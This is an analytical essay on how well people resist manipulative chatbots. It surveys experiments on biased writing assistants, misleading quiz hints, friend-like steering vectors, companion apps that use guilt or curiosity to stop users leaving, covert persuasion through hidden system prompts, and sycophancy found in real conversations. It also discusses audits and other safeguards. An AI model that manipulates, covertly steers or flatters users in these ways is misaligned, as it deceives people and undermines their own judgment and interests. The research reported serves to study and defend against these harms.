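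This doesn't mean that Sara should hear out every chatbot. The believers in these experiments benefited from listening because researchers had told the model to argue against their theory, and most such theories are false. Chatbots told to argue for such theories persuaded people about as well. A user who always listens is helped by the first kind of chatbot and harmed by the second, and she cannot tell from the conversation which kind she is using.

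### When the standard itself shifts

So far the chatbot has got around Sara's values without changing them. Writing with an AI assistant may change a person's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was biased for or against social media. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that more than 1,500 people took part. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably short-lived.

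More recently, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The subjects included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people have moral views on both. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

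Warnings worked much better against chatbots that argued about politics. This may be because an argument comes from somebody else, so a warned user can consider it without adopting it, whereas a suggestion she accepts becomes part of her own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which writers took ideas from an assistant's suggestions while feeling fully in control. If Sara writes to her sister about her savings and accepts the suggestion "I've been far too timid with money", she has no outside claim to compare with her values, because the claim now seems to be her own.

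Repeated exposure to a biased AI can also shift judgments that don't depend on argument. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each answer, participants saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own, which they did in about a third of the cases where the two differed. Over 300 rounds, their own judgments became more biased. Judging faces is very different from deciding what matters in life, and no experiment here followed anyone's values over months of use. But if a person's values shift slightly each week toward a chatbot's advice, the advice will keep seeming consistent with those values.

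Sara could write her standard down and compare her views with it later. If she has a note from last year that reads "never risk the emergency money", she will at least know that she has changed her mind and can ask why. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

### Values, facts and when to stop arguing

The filter fails in the table because it uses values to answer a question of fact. A value is a judgment about what matters or what is right, such as Sara's rule about emergency money. A factual belief is about how things are, such as whether the fund can lose a third of its worth in a year. Sara can use her rule to decide what to do if the fund is risky, but not to find out whether it is. Rejecting a claim about inflation because it conflicts with being a careful saver is the same kind of mistake, since prices rise at the same rate whatever she values.

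Refusing to argue makes most sense when no fact could change the answer. If the chatbot suggests that Sara hide the transfer from her husband, or put in money she has promised to someone else, she doesn't need to rebut the suggestion. The same applies when a commitment is meant to hold up under pressure. For example, someone who has given up gambling gains nothing by reconsidering the decision every time they see an advertisement.

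It can also be reasonable on a question of fact, if the other side would have made a convincing case whether or not it was true. The strength of an argument as evidence depends on this comparison:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing such a case if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

Suppose Sara thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the fund suits her. A chatbot instructed to sell it might produce a convincing case 90 per cent of the time if the fund suits her and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Hearing that case should raise her estimate only to about 11 per cent. If the case came instead from an independent adviser, who makes a convincing case for 90 per cent of suitable funds but only 10 per cent of unsuitable ones, it should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why Sara can remain unpersuaded by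 an argument she can't answer when she knows the chatbot was instructed to sell her the fund.

This reasoning applies to the chatbot's overall argument, not to each fact in it. If the chatbot says Sara's account pays less than inflation, she can look up both rates in a few minutes on sites the bank does not run. If the claim turns out to be true, she can then decide how much safety is worth to her.

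## Which users resist better, and what maturity contributes

Sara has to decide for herself how much safety is worth to her, and people tend to assume that a mature adult makes this kind of decision better than a teenager. But "maturity" has at least three meanings, and someone can be mature in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings of maturity

Maturity can mean development, the changes in thinking and self-control that come with growing up. It can also mean knowledge and experience, such as what Sara knows about funds, sales tactics and chatbots. The two often go together, but a 20-year-old finance student may know far more about funds than her grandfather does.

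In his 1784 essay "What is enlightenment?", the philosopher Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed people for it if they had the understanding but lacked the courage to use it. His examples were adults who let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor decide what they eat. Someone who knows a lot about money is still immature in this sense if she does whatever a chatbot recommends.

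Kant's standard is more realistic if it means that Sara chooses whom to rely on and makes the final decision herself. Nobody could meet it if it meant taking no guidance. Sara can't audit a fund that holds shares in 600 companies, so she has to rely on somebody's figures.

Researchers can test knowledge and record age, though age is only a rough guide to development. But they have no accepted measure of maturity in Kant's sense. The closest substitute is probably need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Experimenters also count how often people follow a chatbot's recommendations, but people may follow good advice after thinking it through.

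### How children learn to doubt

Children acquire vigilance in stages. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologists Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber found that three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker over that from a mean one. Children were about four before they grasped that a speaker described as a liar was saying something false. At five and six, they were still getting better at recognising a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive.

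In a 1999 review of research on children as consumers, Deborah Roedder John reported that most five-year-olds can tell television advertisements from programmes, but usually need another two or three years to understand that advertisements are meant to persuade them. Even then, they often fail to use this knowledge unless something reminds them. Adults have a similar weakness if Levine is right that people rarely consider that someone might be lying unless something prompts them to.

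This research involved puppets, people and television, so it shows only indirectly how children would cope with a manipulative chatbot. A chatbot gives them fewer cues, since it sounds friendly whatever its instructions are and has no advertising breaks.

Many children use chatbots at an age when these skills are still developing, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The American non-profit Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36 per cent of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot, as had 55 per cent of 11-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds. These figures are approximate, because an even spread would put only about 135 children in each year group.

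### Teenagers and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have had only a chatbot to talk to.

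Opinions of these companions varied widely between countries. Almost half of Australian users rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent of Polish users. The survey covered the same ages in every country, so something other than age must explain the gap. It may be culture, the products on offer or how people use rating scales.

Teenagers also use chatbots more than they enjoy them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 47 per cent of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11 per cent of those who had ever used it said they enjoyed it "a lot". The simplest explanation is that they treat it as a tool, like a search engine, but the Youth AI Safety Institute also suggests that they may feel ambivalent about using it. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they turn to chatbots when stressed, lonely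 or anxious, as well as for homework.

These surveys measure how many young people could be exposed to manipulation. They didn't test how well young people resist it, so they can't show that a 16-year-old is easier to steer than a 40-year-old. Adults use AI for company too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33 per cent of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. That matches the Gallup figure for young people, though the questions differed. Younger adults were more likely to have used AI this way, but heavy use of AI was a much better predictor than age.

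### Older adults

Evidence on older people comes mainly from research on news, and it is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that during the 2016 American election campaign, Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake-news sites as the youngest group did. In 2024, however, Mubashir Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments with 11,561 Americans and found that older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, though they were also more inclined to call any headline false.

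Both results can be true because sharing an article is different from judging it. The experiments put people on their guard by asking whether each headline was true, and nobody asks this on Facebook. Older users may also see more false stories or be less familiar with how social media works. A chatbot conversation is more like Facebook than like the experiments, since nothing prompts the user to rate each claim. That is a reason for concern about older users, but not evidence that chatbots can manipulate them more easily.

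Resistance almost certainly grows during childhood, but it may not keep rising steadily with age. The evidence beyond childhood shows no simple trend, and in experiments on flattering chatbots, Cheng and colleagues found that adults' age made little difference.

### A quiz with misleading hints

An early experiment looked for traits that help people resist misleading AI. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, built a game modelled on the television quiz "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?". Players had to answer 12 general-knowledge questions, each with four options, and could ask for a hint written by Llama 2, a Meta model now long out of date. They knew that some hints were misleading but not how many. If they answered without a hint, they sometimes saw a message asking whether they were sure and arguing for a different answer.

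The researchers ran the game at two events in Poland. Visitors played 266 games at a mathematics day attended mostly by high-school students, and 48 at a conference on machine learning, the field that produces language models. Players saw 1,373 misleading hints and followed 33 per cent of them. When players had first chosen the right answer and then saw a hint supporting a wrong one, they switched to it about 17 per cent of the time.

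Players who had seen more truthful hints were more likely to trust the next one and less likely to reject a misleading one. For each step up the study's scale of past accuracy (probably one standard deviation), players rejected misleading hints about 7 percentage points less often. Players who saw hints more often also trusted them more. Age, gender, education and attending the student event rather than the AI conference made no detectable difference to either outcome.

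Wilczyński and colleagues suggest that everyone may be about equally vulnerable, but their data are too limited to establish this. The estimated gap between men and women in rejecting misleading hints was about 8 percentage points, larger than the effect of past accuracy but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 48 games from the conference, the study could also have been too small to detect a real advantage for AI experts. The oldest age group was everyone over 40, so the results can't show how people in their seventies compare.

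The measure of resistance was also crude. A player counted as detecting a misleading hint whenever she chose a different answer, even if she already knew the right one or guessed. Following hints was often sensible, because the hints that players asked for were right 62.5 per cent of the time, while a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Trusting a source that has been right before is normally a good habit, but an operator can exploit it. Sara's bank may have a chatbot that has correctly answered twenty questions about card fees and opening hours. Those answers show that it is competent on simple matters, but not that it will be candid about a fund that earns the bank money. First impressions may matter most, since Wilczyński and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI perform well at the start were more likely to trust it too much later. Using a chatbot can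 therefore make a user less careful, although experience of investing makes her more careful.

### Knowledge, trust and liking to think

Knowing a subject should help users resist manipulation about it. The briefing by Guo and colleagues helped people most on unfamiliar topics, presumably because they needed less help with familiar ones. But knowing about investments doesn't help someone judge a medical claim, and nobody knows every subject people ask chatbots about.

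It is less clear whether people who understand AI resist it better. In a 2025 paper, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. But willingness to use AI is different from the ability to resist a particular attempt at steering. Orchinik and Rand's warning made people harder to persuade, but their study tested the effect of a fresh reminder, not of what people already knew about AI.

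In the AI Watchdog experiment, 150 people used a manipulative chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also gave them a 20-item test of how well they could spot misinformation and a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, including how much they trusted it. The table shows how these scores correlated with how often people flagged manipulative replies and how often they followed manipulative recommendations.

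| Trait | Flagged manipulative replies | Followed manipulative recommendations | Said manipulation was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at spotting misinformation | 0.19 | −0.07 | – |
| Trust in AI | – | 0.22 | −0.33 |

People who were better at spotting misinformation noticed somewhat more of the manipulation but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else. With 150 people, the true correlation between this skill and following the recommendations could be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.09, so the skill may give some protection that the study was too small to detect. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the recommendations and were less aware of any manipulation.

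Participants filled in both questionnaires after talking to the chatbot, so the conversation may have influenced their trust scores. Someone who went along with the chatbot and noticed nothing wrong has good reason to report trusting AI. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest another problem with treating trust as a weakness, because an honest chatbot could more easily correct people who trusted AI more.

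Need for cognition has received less attention in research on manipulative chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people received biased recommendations from an AI while judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Apparently, giving people time to think does little if they don't want to use it. That would fit Kant's view that understanding is useless without the resolve to apply it, though the study concerned one specialised task.

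### Loneliness and distress

A person's state of mind can change within a day, unlike traits such as age and education, which change slowly. Loneliness is a concern because a lonely user may value the chatbot's company and have nobody else to ask for a second opinion. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

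One experiment suggests that AI use can make people slightly lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with those who stopped for a day, the people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, spent more time socialising and met more people face to face. The effect on loneliness was small (a coefficient of −0.10) but was still present two weeks after they started using AI again (−0.16).

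Of these users, 84 per cent used AI most often to get work or other tasks done, so the cause is probably not that a chatbot had replaced a friend. Zhao and colleagues report that during the break, people asked others for help with things they would normally have given AI. Asking a colleague to look over a letter improves the letter, starts a conversation, and involves someone who might say that the bank's advice sounds odd.

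None of this shows that lonely people are easier to manipulate. Evidence on distress is equally indirect. In the British study of personal advice, people with the most severe problems reported following GPT-4o's suggestions less often than the average among all who discussed a problem. Distress may make people more open to advice but also make it harder to carry out. Researchers can't ethically try to steer people in a crisis towards harmful choices, so direct evidence is likely to remain scarce.

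### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Attachment to a chatbot takes time to develop, and most experiments are too short to observe it. Kirk and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a chatbot that acted like a friend by joking, claiming feelings and experiences of its own, and showing an interest in the user. Others got a formal, tool-like chatbot that did none of this. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics.

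Telling a model to be friendly gives only rough control, so the researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to the model's internal activity as it writes. They multiplied the pattern by a value from −1 (most tool-like) to +1 (most friend-like), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The table shows how many points higher participants rated the friend-like versions than the tool-like ones on 100-point scales.

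| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

The friendly chatbot was 11 points more engaging than the tool-like one in the first session but 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations rose, and it rose faster among people with the friendly version. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction, though they don't claim that participants became addicted.

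By this measure, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more and like it less. That figure sounds alarming, but if people's ratings merely drifted at random, about a quarter would fit the pattern by chance. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. The researchers express the difference as the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number exposed per extra case = 1 ÷ (share affected in one group − share affected in the other)

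There was about one extra case for every 23 people who used friend-like chatbots rather than tool-like ones, or about 4 per 100. Among people who used a friend-like chatbot and also discussed emotional matters, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 per 100, compared with people who did neither.

The results on reliance bear most directly on resistance, because this measure included acting on the chatbot's advice. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Yet they rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance reflects the subject, since a talk about a troubled marriage produces more advice to act on than a talk about tax policy. But the results suggest that a user's reliance on a chatbot can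 grow even when she doesn't find it especially useful.

Attachment peaked at a friend-likeness setting of about 0.5, and the most friend-like version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak. Four weeks of conversation with the friendly versions did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

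Nobody tried to manipulate the participants in this study. It shows that ordinary adults grow attached to a chatbot within a month, but not whether attached users follow bad advice more readily. It also used a 2024 model much smaller than the leading ones, and people might react differently to a chatbot they chose themselves.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

Some companion apps put pressure on users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, so such pressure is not inevitable in these products. The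 apps may have changed since 2025.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
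|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer, but none seems to have done so by making the chat more enjoyable. The hint worked by making people curious. The more forceful replies made some people angry, and they wrote back to object. Among people who sent at least one more message, about three quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite about it. After the companion pretended to grab their arm, one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

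Good manners are usually a sign of maturity, but here they kept people in a conversation they had decided to end. People can have the judgment to recognise pressure and still respond to it as if it came from a person. Readers also objected least to the most effective tactic, the hint. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to say they would stop using the app.

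Participants didn't need to be attached to the AI for this to work. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues think that appeals to guilt might become stronger in a long relationship, but they did not test this. Participants also had less reason to leave than real users, because the researchers had paid them to chat and told them when to say goodbye. Staying for another minute and a half was only a small inconvenience, and someone in a hurry might have ignored the hint.

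### How much people differ from one another and from themselves

The measured differences between users are mostly small. Trust in AI had one of the clearer links with following manipulative advice, at a correlation of 0.22. If scores are bell-shaped, a correlation can be turned into the chance that someone who is above average on one measure is also above average on the other:

chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

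For a correlation (*r*) of 0.22 this gives 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with no link. Using trust in AI to pick out the easily steered users would therefore be wrong about 43 per cent of the time. The published figures also imply that people whose trust was one standard deviation higher followed about 4 to 5 percentage points more of the manipulative recommendations. In the same experiment, dismissible alerts reduced compliance by 18 percentage points.

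Circumstances often matter more than these traits. De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to each reply at random, so the groups should have been about equally mature on average, yet one sentence from the chatbot made the average stay six times as long. In the quiz, players' trust depended on the hints they had already seen. In the four-week study, people's attachment changed while their age and education stayed the same. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, similarly says that persuasion depends on who the user is, what they believed beforehand and the context.

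A person's maturity in practice therefore probably varies by day and by subject. Sara may question the bank's chatbot closely on a quiet Saturday but accept its advice on the night after a funeral, because she is tired and its replies have been kind. None of these studies tested this directly by exposing the same people to similar steering when they were calm and when they were upset. But a chatbot may be able to detect her state from what she writes, since models trained on approval have learned to identify simulated users who were easier to influence. Laws that protect minors cannot cover this kind of temporary weakness in adults.

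## What individual vigilance leaves uncovered

The most reassuring evidence about AI manipulation comes from people who used a chatbot for their own everyday tasks. In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. Velez and colleagues instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant and had it wait for the topic to come up. The assistant barely changed their views over eight weeks.

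### Eight weeks of covert argument

The voters, from California, Florida and South Dakota, spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, which could search the web, read files and hold voice conversations. Velez and colleagues then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The table compares hidden and open persuasion, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

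| Shift towards the side argued | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The assistant had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across basic income in a conversation. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The researchers also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might have given it even fewer chances.

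Scarce openings explain only part of the result. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off quickly. For people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, it was about three times the overall average, but that comparison is not randomised, so it is only weak evidence.

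None of this shows that users protected themselves. Compared with other participants, people with the steering assistant rated theirs slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on five-point scales, but trusted it just as much. Many had nothing to resist, and most of the rest had only a few passing remarks to resist.

The experiment could understate what a determined company might achieve, because Velez and colleagues used only a restrained system prompt and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

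### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Simon thinks that laboratory results exaggerate the danger because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI would therefore make political persuasion about a quarter to a half cheaper, but still far from free.

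People also seldom talk to chatbots about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. A chatbot that kept raising politics uninvited would risk the sort of attention that Grok attracted over South Africa. Even the restrained version had a commercial drawback, since people who used it were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it.

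This argument is much weaker when the user raises the subject. Sara asked the bank's chatbot about her savings, and the readers asked a chatbot to help them choose a book, so neither chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring the subject up. Velez and colleagues saw the difference on their own platform when, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions either to be positive about social media or to give a balanced account. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

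Laboratory studies of political persuasion therefore probably overstate how much a general-purpose assistant could sway people by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Studies of shopping, money and personal advice are likely to be a better guide, because people use chatbots for these things. But these studies still leave out much of what matters, such as large sums of money and the chance to talk to a spouse before deciding.

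Repeated discussion does not always wear people down either. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their convictions stayed mostly stable. But in the first few rounds, the software offered participants ready-made objections to encourage them to challenge the chatbot, which a company trying to steer its customers would be unlikely to do.

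### What happens in real conversations

Field data on harm are rare because companies keep conversations private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values.

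| What the system found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that it had distorted them | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

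The study does not measure how often operators steer people. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and users often sought that agreement. In some of the worst cases, it agreed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user. The figures show that an assistant can do harm without a hidden commercial or political aim, but not how much harm such an aim would add.

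These figures are also uncertain in both directions. Another version of Claude did the rating, and its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four steps. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

### One percentage point among ten million people

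An effect too small to matter to one user can matter to an operator with millions of them:

people changed = number of users × average shift

If eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a policy by one percentage point among 10 million users, 100,000 people would change sides. The experiment by Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of about that size, but the interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the policy could gain 370,000 supporters, gain none, or lose 160,000. The assistant in the experiment also argued against each person's existing view, but a company that wanted everyone to support basic income could not win over users who already did. It would therefore gain fewer than 100,000 even if the estimate were right.

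The same arithmetic shows why individual care may not solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 1 per cent of 10 million customers to overpay by $50 each. The average customer can expect to lose 50 cents, while ten minutes of checking would take $3.33 worth of her time at the earlier rate of $20 an hour, so checking isn't worthwhile for her. Yet together the customers lose $5 million. Whenever the loss is spread this thinly, each person can act sensibly and the operator can still profit.

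### Limits that no habit removes

An operator can learn from all its conversations, while a user sees only her own. Suppose Sara's bank wants to know whether a new line in the system prompt makes more customers choose the fund, raising the share from 20 to 21 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it would need to try each version on about 26,000 customers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large bank could do that in days, but no customer could detect a one-point change from her own chats, however carefully she read them. And if customers learn to distrust long, glowing descriptions, the bank can test shorter ones.

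Users' attention is also limited. Checking ten conversations a week for ten minutes each takes about 87 hours a year. In the eight-week experiment, more than 96 per cent of conversations with the steering assistant did not mention basic income. A participant who checked every conversation for covert persuasion on that topic would nearly always have found nothing, even though the assistant had a hidden aim.

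The people most at risk may be the least able to protect themselves. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of both risk and actual harm when users were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. These are correlations, and the harm may have made some users more dependent. But a person in acute distress is likely to struggle to notice a slanted answer, work out who benefits, look for independent sources and act on her own judgment, so advice to do these things will mostly help people who are already coping.

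Thoughtful people are not necessarily safer. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, the people who reported changing their opinions most tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and outgoing, and to score higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy such thinking may take good arguments more seriously, which helps them when the chatbot is honest but makes them easier to mislead when it isn't. However, participants judged their own change of opinion, so these people may just have been more willing to admit to it.

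Finally, one person's care does little for anyone else. If Sara sees through the sales pitch, the next customer will still get it. A careful user's good experience may even mislead others, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved only with the few users who were susceptible. Other people's thumbs-up ratings may also help train the model that Sara uses. And when chatbot users vote in an election, their choices also affect voters who have never used one.

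### Whether outside protection is paternalistic

Some people will object that adults are entitled to take bad advice, enjoy flattery and let a machine make their decisions, and there is evidence that many of them like it. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. They suggest this may show that immediate reactions are a poor way to judge a chatbot, or that users have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

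The paternalism objection is weak against rules on hidden steering. Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good, but a rule that stops the bank from misleading Sara restricts the bank, and she can still buy the fund. A good rating also doesn't count as consent if the user didn't know what she was rating. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the people who rated hidden advertising well objected once they learned of it.

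The charge of paternalism is much stronger against rules that take away something adults knowingly want, such as a companion that flirts or says it will miss them. Someone may know that the affection is simulated and still prefer it to being alone. A setting that lets adults turn such behaviour on or off would respect that choice better than a ban. Most people accept stricter limits for children because their judgment is still developing.

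A government could also use a ban on manipulation to silence arguments it dislikes. Such a ban is harder to abuse if it targets methods, such as lying or concealing who is paying, and leaves people free to argue for any conclusion.

### Safeguards inside the system

A developer can protect users who never check anything by instructing the chatbot to make only accurate claims. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, such an instruction made GPT-4o about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. It doesn't prevent answers that mislead through their choice of true facts. It also fails if the operator can delete it, as Sara's bank could if the only safeguard were a line in its own system prompt. Training the model to refuse deceptive instructions is more robust, because an operator can't remove that training by editing the prompt.

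Developers can also change what training rewards. Williams and colleagues showed what can go wrong when a model learns from users' approval, but replacing users with a reward model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred the reply more likely to disempower the user. Developers could ask people weeks later whether they were glad they took the chatbot's advice. That would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-ups, and people who still held a false belief would probably give the chatbot a good rating.

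Pre-release testing can catch some problems before anyone is exposed to them. Google DeepMind's researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it influences people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues for measuring attempts. Experiments on people are expensive, and trying to persuade participants to commit serious crimes is unethical. Simulated people are cheaper but a poor guide to what real people would believe. An attempt that fails on every test participant might also still succeed with someone more vulnerable. Counting attempts avoids these difficulties, though it doesn't distinguish clumsy attempts from dangerous ones.

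More basically, these tests cover only the instructions the developer has thought of, and an operator can later write different ones. A test will also miss behaviour aimed at a small group of users if it includes nobody like them. And a developer may measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering update in April 2025 without a launch test for sycophancy.

### Audits from outside

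Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so an auditor can look for it by posing as a user and asking the same questions every week. The auditor can then compare the answers over time and with those of other chatbots. If the chatbot's answers suddenly become more political or begin to favour one product, the auditor can ask the operator why.

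This can work even when single users would notice nothing. Suppose an auditor holds 100 conversations like those in the eight-week experiment. If the chatbot raises basic income in 3.4 per cent of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

One mention would prove little, since an honest chatbot sometimes brings up basic income too. The auditor would need enough conversations to show that this chatbot brings it up unusually often and always takes the same side. An operator trying to push users to the left or right in general would be easier to catch, because the slant would affect answers on many subjects.

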